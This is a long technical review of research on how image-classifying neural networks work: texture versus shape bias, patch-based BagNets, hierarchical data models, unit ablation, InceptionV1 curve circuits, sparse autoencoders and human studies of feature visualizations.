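Geirhos and colleagues first tested four ImageNet networks on images without texture, and the networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks could need texture, or they could have done badly only because they had never trained on line drawings. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture point to different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, which searches for an image much as feature inversion does. The image has to match the activations of one photograph, which preserves the shape, and the table *G* of another,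 which records how strongly pairs of channels respond together but not where in the image they do so.

They made 1,280 pictures from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly, so the networks could recognize each shape and texture separately. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons.

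| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages exclude the substantial share of answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Another group of people, told to ignore the shapes and answer by texture, still often chose the shape.

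To find out whether the architecture was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting collection, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer gives away the class. A ResNet-50 that trained on it chose the shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture comes largely from the training images. This network also coped better with almost every distortion they tried, such as noise and low contrast, though not with blur. Its top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs was 82.6%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 managed only 16.4% on the stylized ones. (The first figure is less surprising than it looks, because the stylized training started from weights that had already learned ImageNet.)

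### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how far a network can get with no access to overall shape at all. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which don't widen the receptive field. In the three resulting networks, called BagNets, no unit covers more than 9, 17 or 33 pixels of the image in either direction. If *h*(*p*) is the list of 2,048 activations at position *p* and there are *N* positions, the score of class *k* is

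$$s_k=b_k+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} w_k\cdot h(p)$$

Each patch contributes evidence independently of its position and the rest of the image. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would therefore count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle. An ordinary ResNet-50 also averages over positions, but the features at each position can depend on most or all of the image.

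Geirhos and colleagues tested Brendel and Bethge's BagNets on ImageNet, then trained and tested the same designs on Stylized-ImageNet. The figures are top-5 accuracy:

| Network | Width of the largest patch | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 483 pixels | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

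(Brendel and Bethge's own figures for the middle two on ImageNet are slightly higher, at 87.6% and 80.5%.)

A 17×17-pixel patch covers about 0.6% of a 224×224-pixel image, yet BagNets can match AlexNet using only evidence from such patches. The patches with the strongest evidence suggest how they do this. BagNets identify a tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers on a greenish background, because ImageNet photographs of tench tend to show people holding up the fish. They identify book jackets by the text, so they confuse them with T-shirts and websites.

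A high ImageNet score therefore doesn't show whether a network uses overall shape. A network that can see more of the image may use more of it, and Brendel and Bethge looked for signs of this by masking several separated patches, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, if the patches are far enough apart, masking them together lowers the class score by the sum of the separate drops. VGG-16 came close to this sum for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed from it further, so they combine distant parts of the image to some extent.

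They also gave VGG-16 scrambled versions of photographs, which they synthesized by matching tables like *G*. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these pictures hard to recognize. The test may overstate how well VGG-16 handles scrambled images, because the algorithm preserves statistics of a network's activations and not those of human vision. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets, so the test can't show whether they would do as well.

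### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute both the conflict experiment and its conclusion. They object that the texture pictures contained shapes. For manufactured objects, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of clutter, such as many bottles side by side, so a "bottle texture" includes the outlines of bottles. A second objection is that style transfer covers the background as well as the object with the texture, so a network that adds up evidence over positions gets more evidence for the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues also suspect that the silhouette icons people clicked on made participants more likely to choose by shape.

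Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the second objection in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. When they removed the texture from the background but left it on the object, the measured preference for shape rose substantially across 86 networks, even though the networks and the shapes were unchanged.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the pictures are hard to read. When they asked people to name the texture, agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shape. They also object to reporting a ratio, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. A rising score may therefore only mean that a network has become worse at textures. With all 1,000 ImageNet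 labels available, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the pictures on average and the texture in 21%. The gap still strongly favors texture, but the ratio is calculated from a small minority of the pictures.

Burgert and colleagues think the conflict design shows which cue a network prefers, which may not be the one it relies on. A network may follow the texture when the two cues disagree because the texture is more conspicuous, and still depend mostly on shape in ordinary photographs. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They removed shape by cutting each image into square tiles and shuffling them. A 3×3 grid gives tiles about 75 pixels wide, which breaks up the whole object, and a 6×6 grid gives tiles about 37 pixels wide, which also breaks up its parts. They reduced texture by smoothing the images with a bilateral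 filter. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written names instead of icons.

The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered pictures:

| Alteration | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | ConvNeXtV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 shuffle (global shape) | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| 6×6 shuffle (local shape) | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
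| Smoothing (texture) | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Grayscale (color) | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 96.9% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts, and have no built-in bias toward texture.

The comparison between the second and third rows is not quite fair. When Burgert and colleagues measured the strength of similar alterations on a sample of photographs, the smoothing left 52% of the texture by their measure, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. This difference may explain part of the gap between 79.5% and 27.6%. Shuffling also adds false edges where tiles meet, which smoothing does not. In addition, most of the test pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence. Across ImageNet as a whole, the average share that remained was 62% after smoothing and 24% after the shuffle. So texture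 matters more for typical photographs than the table suggests, although local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes.

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but modern training, which was longer and altered the images in more varied ways, raised the figure in the second row from 27.6% to 61.8%. Burgert and colleagues warn that some of those alterations, such as blanking out part of a picture, resemble shuffling, so training may have partly prepared the network for damaged images. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other convolutional networks, stayed at 24% and 22%, so training may not be the whole explanation.

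Both sides have a point, and they disagree less than their titles imply. Part of the dispute is over what counts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a texture can contain small shapes, while Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of those shapes as local shape. Both groups also find that the features a network relies on depend on its training data. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite photographs, smoothing reduced accuracy much more than it did for everyday objects, and for most of their medical collections the networks depended heavily on color.

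Neither experiment found that an ordinary ResNet-50 depends strongly on the whole object. The 3×3 shuffle is a weak test of this, however, because people kept 96.5% of their accuracy on it even though they can use overall shape. A tile 75 pixels wide may contain a dog's entire head, which is enough to name the animal.

### The same pieces in a different order

Doshi and colleagues devised a stricter test. They used a diffusion model to generate 72 pairs of pictures, where the two pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces in different orders. For example, the pieces may form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. A network that ignored the arrangement would give both pictures the same label and score zero, while random guessing among the nine animals would succeed on one pair in 81 on average.

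ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right (16.7%). The BagNets got between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that the seams between pieces don't reveal the answer. A vision transformer with ordinary supervised training got 23.6%, and the best transformers, which had learned to match images with text, got about 78%. Some of ResNet-50's failures may be due to the style of the pictures, which look like black paintings on gray rather than photographs.

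Training on stylized images barely changed the score, even though it made networks choose the shape much more often in the conflict test. The network that chose the shape 81% of the time may therefore have learned to ignore texture without learning much about how parts fit together.

Doshi and colleagues also compared the activations that different pictures produce in each layer. In a high-scoring transformer, pictures made of the same pieces produced the most similar activations in the early layers, and pictures of the same animal did so in the late layers. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces continued to produce the most similar activations through the last layer. At least in this network, "parts" describes the late layers better than "whole objects" does.

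### Why depth suits images built from parts

If patches are enough for a good score, it is not obvious why deep networks are so much better than shallow ones. One theory is that images have a hierarchy, with objects made of parts and parts made of smaller parts, and that depth lets a network process the hierarchy one level at a time. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, made this theory precise with artificial data that they call the random hierarchy model.

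In this model, each class can produce any of *m* strings of *s* features, each feature can produce any of *m* strings of *s* smaller features, and so on for *L* levels. No string belongs to more than one feature. A small example, with *m*, *s* and *L* all equal to 2, is:

```
class 1 ->  A B  or  C A        A ->  x y  or  z z
class 2 ->  B A  or  A C        B ->  y x  or  x z
                                C ->  y y  or  z x
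```

Class 1 can produce A B, which can become x y y x. The pairs x y and z z are synonyms, because both stand for A. As in the anagrams, the classes differ only in the order of A, B and C, so a classifier that counted pairs but ignored their positions could not tell the classes apart.

A network can solve this by giving the same output for x y and z z, which reduces four letters to two, and then repeating the step. The difficulty is finding the synonyms when the training examples show only letters and classes. Counting makes it possible. This is how often each pair comes first in each class:

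```
first pair        class 1       class 2

x y  or  z z      1/4 each      1/4 each
y x  or  x z      0             1/4 each
y y  or  z x      1/4 each      0
```

Pairs with the same frequencies are synonyms. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated how many examples it takes to tell differences in frequency from chance. With *n* classes, *m* synonyms for each item and *L* levels of pairs, it takes about *n* × *m*<sup>*L*</sup> examples. Deep convolutional networks needed about that many to learn the task, while networks with only two layers needed a fixed share of all possible examples. With eight classes, eight synonyms for each item and three levels, *n* × *m*<sup>*L*</sup> is 4,096, while the number of possible examples is about 16.8 million.

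The trained networks did work level by level. Swapping synonyms at the lowest level did not affect activations from the second layer onward, and swapping those one level up did not affect activations from the third layer onward. But depth alone was not enough for a network to learn the classes. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that every string was equally common in every class, deep networks mostly did little better than guessing, even after training on over 90% of the possible examples. In this theory, a deep network needs local clues to the class, the only kind a BagNet has, to discover the hierarchy.

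The theory explains why depth would help if images had this structure, but it doesn't establish that they do. Real images are messier, since their parts can move, overlap and vary in size.

### Adding noise and regenerating the image

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, looked for the hierarchy in real photographs. They added noise to an ImageNet photograph, stopped partway, and had a diffusion model remove the noise. The more noise they added, the more of the image the model had to generate. With a little noise, the model produced the same leopard with slightly different eyes. With more noise, the class changed but some details survived. For example, a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the car's headlights.

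They then ran 10,000 photographs and their regenerated versions through a ConvNeXt and measured the cosine similarity of the two sets of activations at every layer:

- With little noise, the early layers changed first, while the class scores stayed nearly the same.
- About halfway through the 1,000 noising steps, the similarity of the class scores dropped sharply. The early layers continued to change smoothly.
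- Beyond that point the order was reversed, and the early layers were the most similar of all.

Three ResNets showed the same pattern.

The random hierarchy model predicts the sudden drop. Suppose noise makes the smallest features uncertain, and let *p* be the average probability that a reader who knows the rules assigns to the correct value of one of them. For the feature one level up, this becomes

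$$p'=\frac{a+c\,f\,(1-a)}{a+f\,(1-a)},\qquad a=p^s,\quad c=\frac{m-1}{mv-1}$$

where *v* is the number of different features at each level and *f* is the share of all possible strings that the rules allow. The term *a* is the weight on reading the whole string correctly. A misreading matters only if it happens to be another allowed string, which is why *f* multiplies 1 − *a*. The fraction *c* is the chance that the wrong string is a harmless synonym. With *s* = 2, *v* = 32 and *m* = 8, *f* is 0.25, and repeating the formula from two starting values gives:

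```
level               0      1      2      3      4

less noise        0.60   0.70   0.80   0.88   0.93
more noise        0.20   0.17   0.13   0.09   0.06
```

Above a threshold of about 0.3, neighboring features correct one another's errors and the class becomes nearly certain. Below it, errors accumulate and the class is lost, even though some small features are still correct. The threshold becomes sharper with more levels. If *s* × *f* is greater than 1, so many strings are allowed that errors can't be corrected, and any noise destroys the class in a deep enough hierarchy.

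As a control, Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the procedure using a network with six hidden layers and data that had two classes but no hierarchy. In this test, the inner layers changed along with the class. A deep network therefore doesn't produce the reversed order with just any data, which supports the idea that photographs are hierarchical. Favero (2025) reports in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that the predicted transition also occurs in language.

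The experiment is weaker evidence about the ConvNeXt itself. Sclocchi and colleagues took it as established that deeper layers represent higher-level features, and used the layers to measure what had changed in the images. The results fit that assumption but don't identify the features. Activations in the early layers could stay similar because an ear or a headlight survived, or because patches of the same color stayed in the same places.

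Altered images are good at showing which differences matter to the output. The 6×6 shuffle, for instance, shows that an ordinary ResNet-50 needs some kinds of pattern intact over more than about 37 pixels. The shuffle doesn't show where the network detects them, because any layer with large enough receptive fields could detect them. Measuring every layer, as in the ConvNeXt experiment, narrows the candidates to the layers that respond to the change, but the label may not depend on all of them.

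## Changing the network: removing units and tracing connections

Pictures of a unit that responds to beds show what makes it active, but not whether the network uses it to recognize bedrooms. To find out, experimenters can change the unit and run the photographs through the network again. They usually ablate it, which means holding it at zero for every image and changing nothing else. Veit and colleagues ablated whole residual blocks, and others have ablated single units.

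### Whether units that favor one class matter more

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units with an obvious preference for one class are the important ones. They scored each unit's class selectivity:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here μ<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ<sub>−max</sub> is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

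They then ablated units in a small digit classifier without convolutions, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and measured how much the test loss rose. Selective units were no more important than the rest. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095 in the digit classifier and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where ablating more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or synthesizing images that excite single units, may be misleading.

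The index that Morcos and colleagues use measures how strongly a unit favors one class, but a unit can be easy to name without favoring one class. A wheel detector with an average activation of 6 on five of ten classes and 0 on the other five would score only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues say their results may not carry over to units that are selective for features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected to the other half of the comparison, the measure of damage. In an AlexNet that classified 365 kinds of scene, they ablated a layer 5 unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. If an ablation lowers accuracy on one class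 by 50 points and leaves the other 364 unchanged, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or 0.14 points, so the damage barely shows in an average over classes.

For more than half the units in layer 5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Part of this could be chance, because the largest change across 365 classes will be fairly big even if the changes are random, and each class had only 200 test photographs. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, as in the test of Network Dissection's labels, and ablated one of the resulting mixtures at a time. This lowered accuracy on the worst-hit classes less than removing single units did. The classes worst hit by removing a unit also made sense (waterfall, fountain and hot spring for the waterfall unit), while the few classes that gained slightly had no apparent connection to the unit.

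Zhou and colleagues also found that removing selective units does less damage to overall accuracy, but the more selective a unit was, the more its removal hurt the class that depended on it most. Training also affects how much a network concentrates information in single units. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, switching off a random half of the layer 5 channels at each step, removing any one unit afterward did much less damage to any class. The layer also had far fewer units that matched a label, and accuracy was 2% lower.

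Ablation can only test a network that already has selective units, so it can't show that a network needs them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a term to the training loss that discouraged selectivity. According to Meta AI (2020), this had little effect on performance and sometimes improved it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, a 2023 follow-up, found that selectivity matters for learning in the first few passes through the training images. A trained network may therefore depend on its bed unit for bedrooms even though another network does just as well without one.

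### The units behind one scene label

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked at groups of units. They used a VGG-16 that classified the same 365 kinds of scene and has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked these units by how much damage each did when ablated alone, using training photographs. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on other photographs. These are the results for "ski resort":

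| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All but those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered the middle-column figure to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6 points.

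The 20 units can't recognize a ski resort by themselves, because they take their input from twelve earlier, unaltered convolutional layers. But each class seems to depend mainly on a small group of units in the last layer.

The top four units for ski resorts are automatically labeled as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. The ablation shows that the network uses these units to recognize ski resorts, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct. If the "snow" unit actually responded to any large white area, removing it would reduce the network's ability to recognize ski resorts just as much.

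Experimenters can also switch units on. Bau and colleagues both removed and switched on units in a convolutional image generator, where a unit's effect is visible in the picture. In a generator of church scenes, removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area of trees by 53.3%, and the generator drew the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. A unit's effect therefore depends on the activations around it, even when the experimenter sets the unit to the same value each time.

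### What ablation can hide or exaggerate

Redundancy can hide a unit's role. Suppose units A and B both detect beds, each giving 4 when a bed is present, and the network answers "bedroom" if their sum is more than 3:

```
removed      A + B     "bedroom"?

nothing        8          yes
A              4          yes
B              4          yes
A and B        0          no
```

If two units can substitute for each other, ablating one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing several together avoids this problem. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so Zhou and colleagues built up groups by repeatedly adding the unit whose removal further reduced accuracy on a chosen class the most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number at random made almost no difference.

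The problem gets worse when smaller parts of the network are removed. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) zeroed individual weights instead of units. In the larger networks, the effect of removing one weight was close to noise, so ranking weights by that effect was unreliable. Groups of small weights still mattered.

Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance by putting the network into a state that never normally occurs. Suppose a unit's activation *h* is always between 8 and 12, and a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(9 − *h*). The second unit normally outputs a value between 0 and 1. If an experimenter sets *h* to zero, it outputs 9, which the later layers have never received. Part of any damage then comes from this abnormal value rather than from the missing information.

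Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to its average activation did significantly more damage to CIFAR-10 networks than setting it to zero, although the average seems like a milder change. One likely reason is that many ReLU units are at exactly zero most of the time, so zero is a normal value for them and a constant intermediate activation is not. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which is about language models, repeats the objection that averages can take a model outside its normal range. No replacement value is neutral for every unit, so a result is more convincing if it holds for several replacement values.

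### How InceptionV1 builds a curve

Ablation can show that a unit matters, but not how the network computes that unit's output. To learn how, researchers trace a circuit, which is a set of units and the weights that connect them. The best-studied circuit in a vision network is probably the one leading to ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1. These units respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each unit responds to a different angle.

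The circuit takes up the network's first five layers, which *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail:

1. The first layer consists mostly of color-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which are small patterns of light and dark stripes. A Gabor filter responds to an edge at one angle and in one place.
2. The second layer adds together Gabor filters that are negatives of each other, so it no longer matters which side of the edge is dark.
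3. The third layer joins these edges into lines and very small curves. About a quarter of its units are line detectors.
4. Layer 3a builds early curve detectors.
5. Layer 3b combines early curves and lines into the final curve detectors.

A simplified filter shows how weights can do this. Suppose the layer below has three channels, for short lines that rise to the right, lie flat or fall to the right, each giving 1 where it finds its line. This 3×3 filter detects an arch:

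```
rising line     flat line      falling line

 0  0  0         0  1  0         0  0  0
 1  0 -1         0  0  0        -1  0  1
 0  0  0         0 -1  0         0  0  0
```

An arch has a rising line on the left, a flat one at the top and a falling one on the right, so it scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Turned upside down, it scores −3. A flat line across the top row scores 1. With a bias of −2 and a ReLU, only the upright arch gives an output above zero.

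*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar layout in the weights of InceptionV1. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each final one. If the two respond most to similar angles, the positive weights lie along the curve that the final one detects, so a matching short curve at any point along it raises the final detector's activation. If they respond most to opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative. The weights of the other curve detectors follow the same pattern, rotated.

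These grids are slightly simplified too. InceptionV1 reduces the number of channels with a 1×1 convolution before applying the 5×5 one. The published grids show the product of the two sets of weights, without the ReLU in between. They also omit many small weights whose role is unknown.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested what the final units respond to with drawings of curves at various angles and radii. The best drawings raised a unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Each unit responded most strongly at one angle and gradually less on either side of it. Changes in color or brightness made little difference. When they rotated photographs that excited one unit, its response faded as the next unit's grew.

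A unit might also respond to any shape that has an edge at the right angle. To test this, the researchers drew two straight lines meeting at a corner, then rounded the corner in steps. The units responded somewhat to the corner and more strongly as it became rounder. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

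For one unit, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing the activations. Nearly all of the strongest activations came from curves, but strong activations are rare, and the unit outputs zero about 89% of the time. To account for both strength and frequency, the researchers multiplied each activation by how often it occurs. If a unit gives 1 at 90 positions and 100 at one position, the strong response adds 100 to the total and the weak ones together add 90. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's output.

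That leaves 45% for images in which Cammarata saw no suitable curve. The researchers attribute much of this to curves too subtle to notice, which became visible when they synthesized a picture of the layer 3a activity that had excited the unit. These pictures are weaker evidence than the drawings because many of the layer 3a units that feed a curve detector detect curves themselves, so a picture made from their activity would tend to contain curves anyway.

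The most demanding test was to write the weights by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial circuit built from the researchers' account of how the original works. A small program set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of units over five layers, without copying them from InceptionV1. The artificial curve detectors responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did across a range of angles and radii, but they handled color and texture less well. This shows that the described method is enough to detect curves, though the trained circuit may also do other things, and the unexplained small weights may account for some of the difference.

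Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit for dog heads through four layers. It has separate routes for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other before a later unit combines them. Some units in the circuit respond to a head joined to a neck only if the head is on the correct side. So InceptionV1 represents some arrangements of parts, even though ResNet-50 did poorly at naming animals made from the same pieces in different orders. A network can contain a detector for an arrangement that has little effect on the final label.

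### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units are harder to describe. One in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, which share no feature that would explain the combination. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. They make circuits hard to read because, if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for up to 25 different connections.

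A network may gain something from this arrangement. InceptionV1 has a fairly pure car detector in layer 4c, which looks for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the information about cars is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and think it lets a layer represent more features than it has units. Here is how two units could represent three features, with the last three columns showing what the next layer can compute from them after ReLU:

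```
                unit 1   unit 2     dog       cat       car
                                   u1 - u2   u2 - u1   u1 + u2 - 1

dog               1        0         1         0         0
cat               0        1         0         1         0
car               1        1         0         0         1
dog and cat       1        1         0         0         1
```

The next layer can tell all three apart as long as dogs and cats don't appear together. If they do, it detects a car.

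A display with one picture per unit would be misleading here. The picture for unit 1 might show a dog, a car or a mixture of the two, and no picture would show that the layer represents cars by having both units active. Ablation would also be confusing. Setting unit 1 to zero makes dogs disappear and turns every car into a cat, which someone could easily take as evidence that unit 1 detects the difference between cars and cats.

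*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes an index to measure the problem in ResNet-50. The index is high if the image patches that excite a channel fall into separate groups, and if those groups match different class labels and different descriptions in words. The paper compares the result with what chance would produce, then changes patches in the images to check that they affect the channel. *DUNE* (2026) splits such units, for example one that responds to dogs, violins and oceans, while trying to preserve the network's accuracy. It starts from a unit's strongest activations, so it can miss a meaning that produces only weak ones, as a grid of dataset examples can.

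### Sparse autoencoders

If features are spread over several units, it makes more sense to look for directions, meaning particular combinations of units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions and describes each set of activations using only a few of them. Let *x* be a layer's activations at one position. The autoencoder approximates them as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

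where *d*ᵢ is a direction, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how active it is, and *b* is a constant. Training reduces the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty:

$$\Bigl\lVert x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Bigr\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The penalty favors descriptions with few active directions. In the example above, the activations for a car are 1 and 1. With the directions (1, 0) for dogs, (0, 1) for cats and (1, 1) for cars, an autoencoder could describe these activations exactly as either a dog plus a cat or a car. The penalty is 2λ for the first description and about 1.41λ (λ times the length of the car direction) for the second, so training favors the car. For the same reason, the autoencoder wrongly describes an image that contains a dog and a cat as a car.

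Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. The autoencoder for layer 3b described the branch of the layer that contains the curve detectors, and had eight times as many directions as that branch. Each autoencoder trained on 5 billion sets of activations, taken from ten positions in each image.

The ten original curve detectors leave gaps at some angles. Gorton tested the autoencoder's directions on the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some directions matched the known detectors, and others responded at angles where no single unit did. Another unit in the layer responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into a direction for each curve, plus a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error.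 With a larger λ, it became weaker and the two single-curve directions became stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the list of features depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples, not a systematic test. The drawn curves are good evidence of what the new directions respond to, but testing whether later layers use them would require changing those directions and watching the output. Gorton also trained on one branch at a time, assuming that each feature stays within a branch. Later experiments on the whole of layer 3b showed that many features are spread across branches, and that even the most concentrated one had only about 80% of its positive weight in the curve detectors' branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and adds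 examples of features spread over more than one layer.

It is difficult to measure whether the directions are better than units. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained autoencoders on a ResNet-18, with 16,384 directions, of which 16 could be active at once. It scored each direction by the share of its top images that belonged to the most common class among them. Giving more weight to features with a single meaning during training raised the score. But like class selectivity, this measure would give a perfect curve detector a low score, because clocks, cups and wheels all contain curves.

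### From ten units to a whole network

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) estimated how channels throughout ResNet-50 affect the output without removing any of them. It used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a method called integrated gradients, which divides the predicted class's score among a layer's activations. The contributions were concentrated in far fewer places than the activations, so much of the activation in a feature map may have little effect on the label.

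Automatic methods can also search for the connections that matter to one class. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that AlexNet's class units needed a median of 5% of the connections to keep 85% of their original accuracy, measured by substituting the reduced circuit's output for the full network's. But 5% of AlexNet's 60 million parameters would still be 3 million, far more than anyone has explained by hand. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) looks for smaller circuits, one for each visual concept, and checks them by ablating all their units and measuring how far the class scores fall. A large fall shows that the class scores depend on the circuit. Showing that the circuit is enough to produce those scores requires removing everything else, which is more likely to cause activations unlike the network's usual ones.

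Understanding a circuit as thoroughly as the curve detectors are understood takes much longer than finding one. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* sorts all 1,056 units in the first five layers into families, but many units got only a few minutes' attention, and some in layer 3b fit no simple description. The later layers, which contain the units for animals and objects, have been studied even less.

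## Experiments with people: do the pictures help them predict or learn?

Pictures of a network can help people predict its responses or learn how it works, and researchers test these separately. In a prediction experiment, people look at pictures of a unit and then say how it will respond to new photographs. In a learning experiment, students use an explainer of the network and then answer questions about it. Someone can do well at one task and badly at the other. A person who has never heard of convolution can match a photograph of a dog to a unit whose pictures all show dogs, and a student who can work out a feature map by hand may not know what any unit in layer 4 responds to.

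Either way, a score means little without a comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI systems work internally, defines an explanation's utility as people's accuracy at predicting a model's behavior with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. Accuracy without the explanation can be better than chance, because people can sometimes work out part of the answer from the question alone.

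### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the activations of channels inside InceptionV1. Earlier experiments had tested people only on a network's final decisions. On each trial, one side of the screen showed nine reference images that activate a channel strongly, and the other side showed nine that activate it weakly. In the middle were two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant chose the one they thought would activate the channel more, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer.

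Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images, made using Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, and 92% of the time with photographs. With no reference images, they stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it on 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. The result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the photographs only as a baseline.

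Accuracy was fairly high in most layers, from early ones that respond to stripes and colors to later ones that respond to parts of objects. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in most layers. Participants didn't know which layer a channel came from. Later features evidently aren't much harder to match, even though they may be more complex. But matching is easier than naming a feature, because a participant can see that a new photograph resembles the nine on one side without deciding whether what they share is fur, the color brown or dogs.

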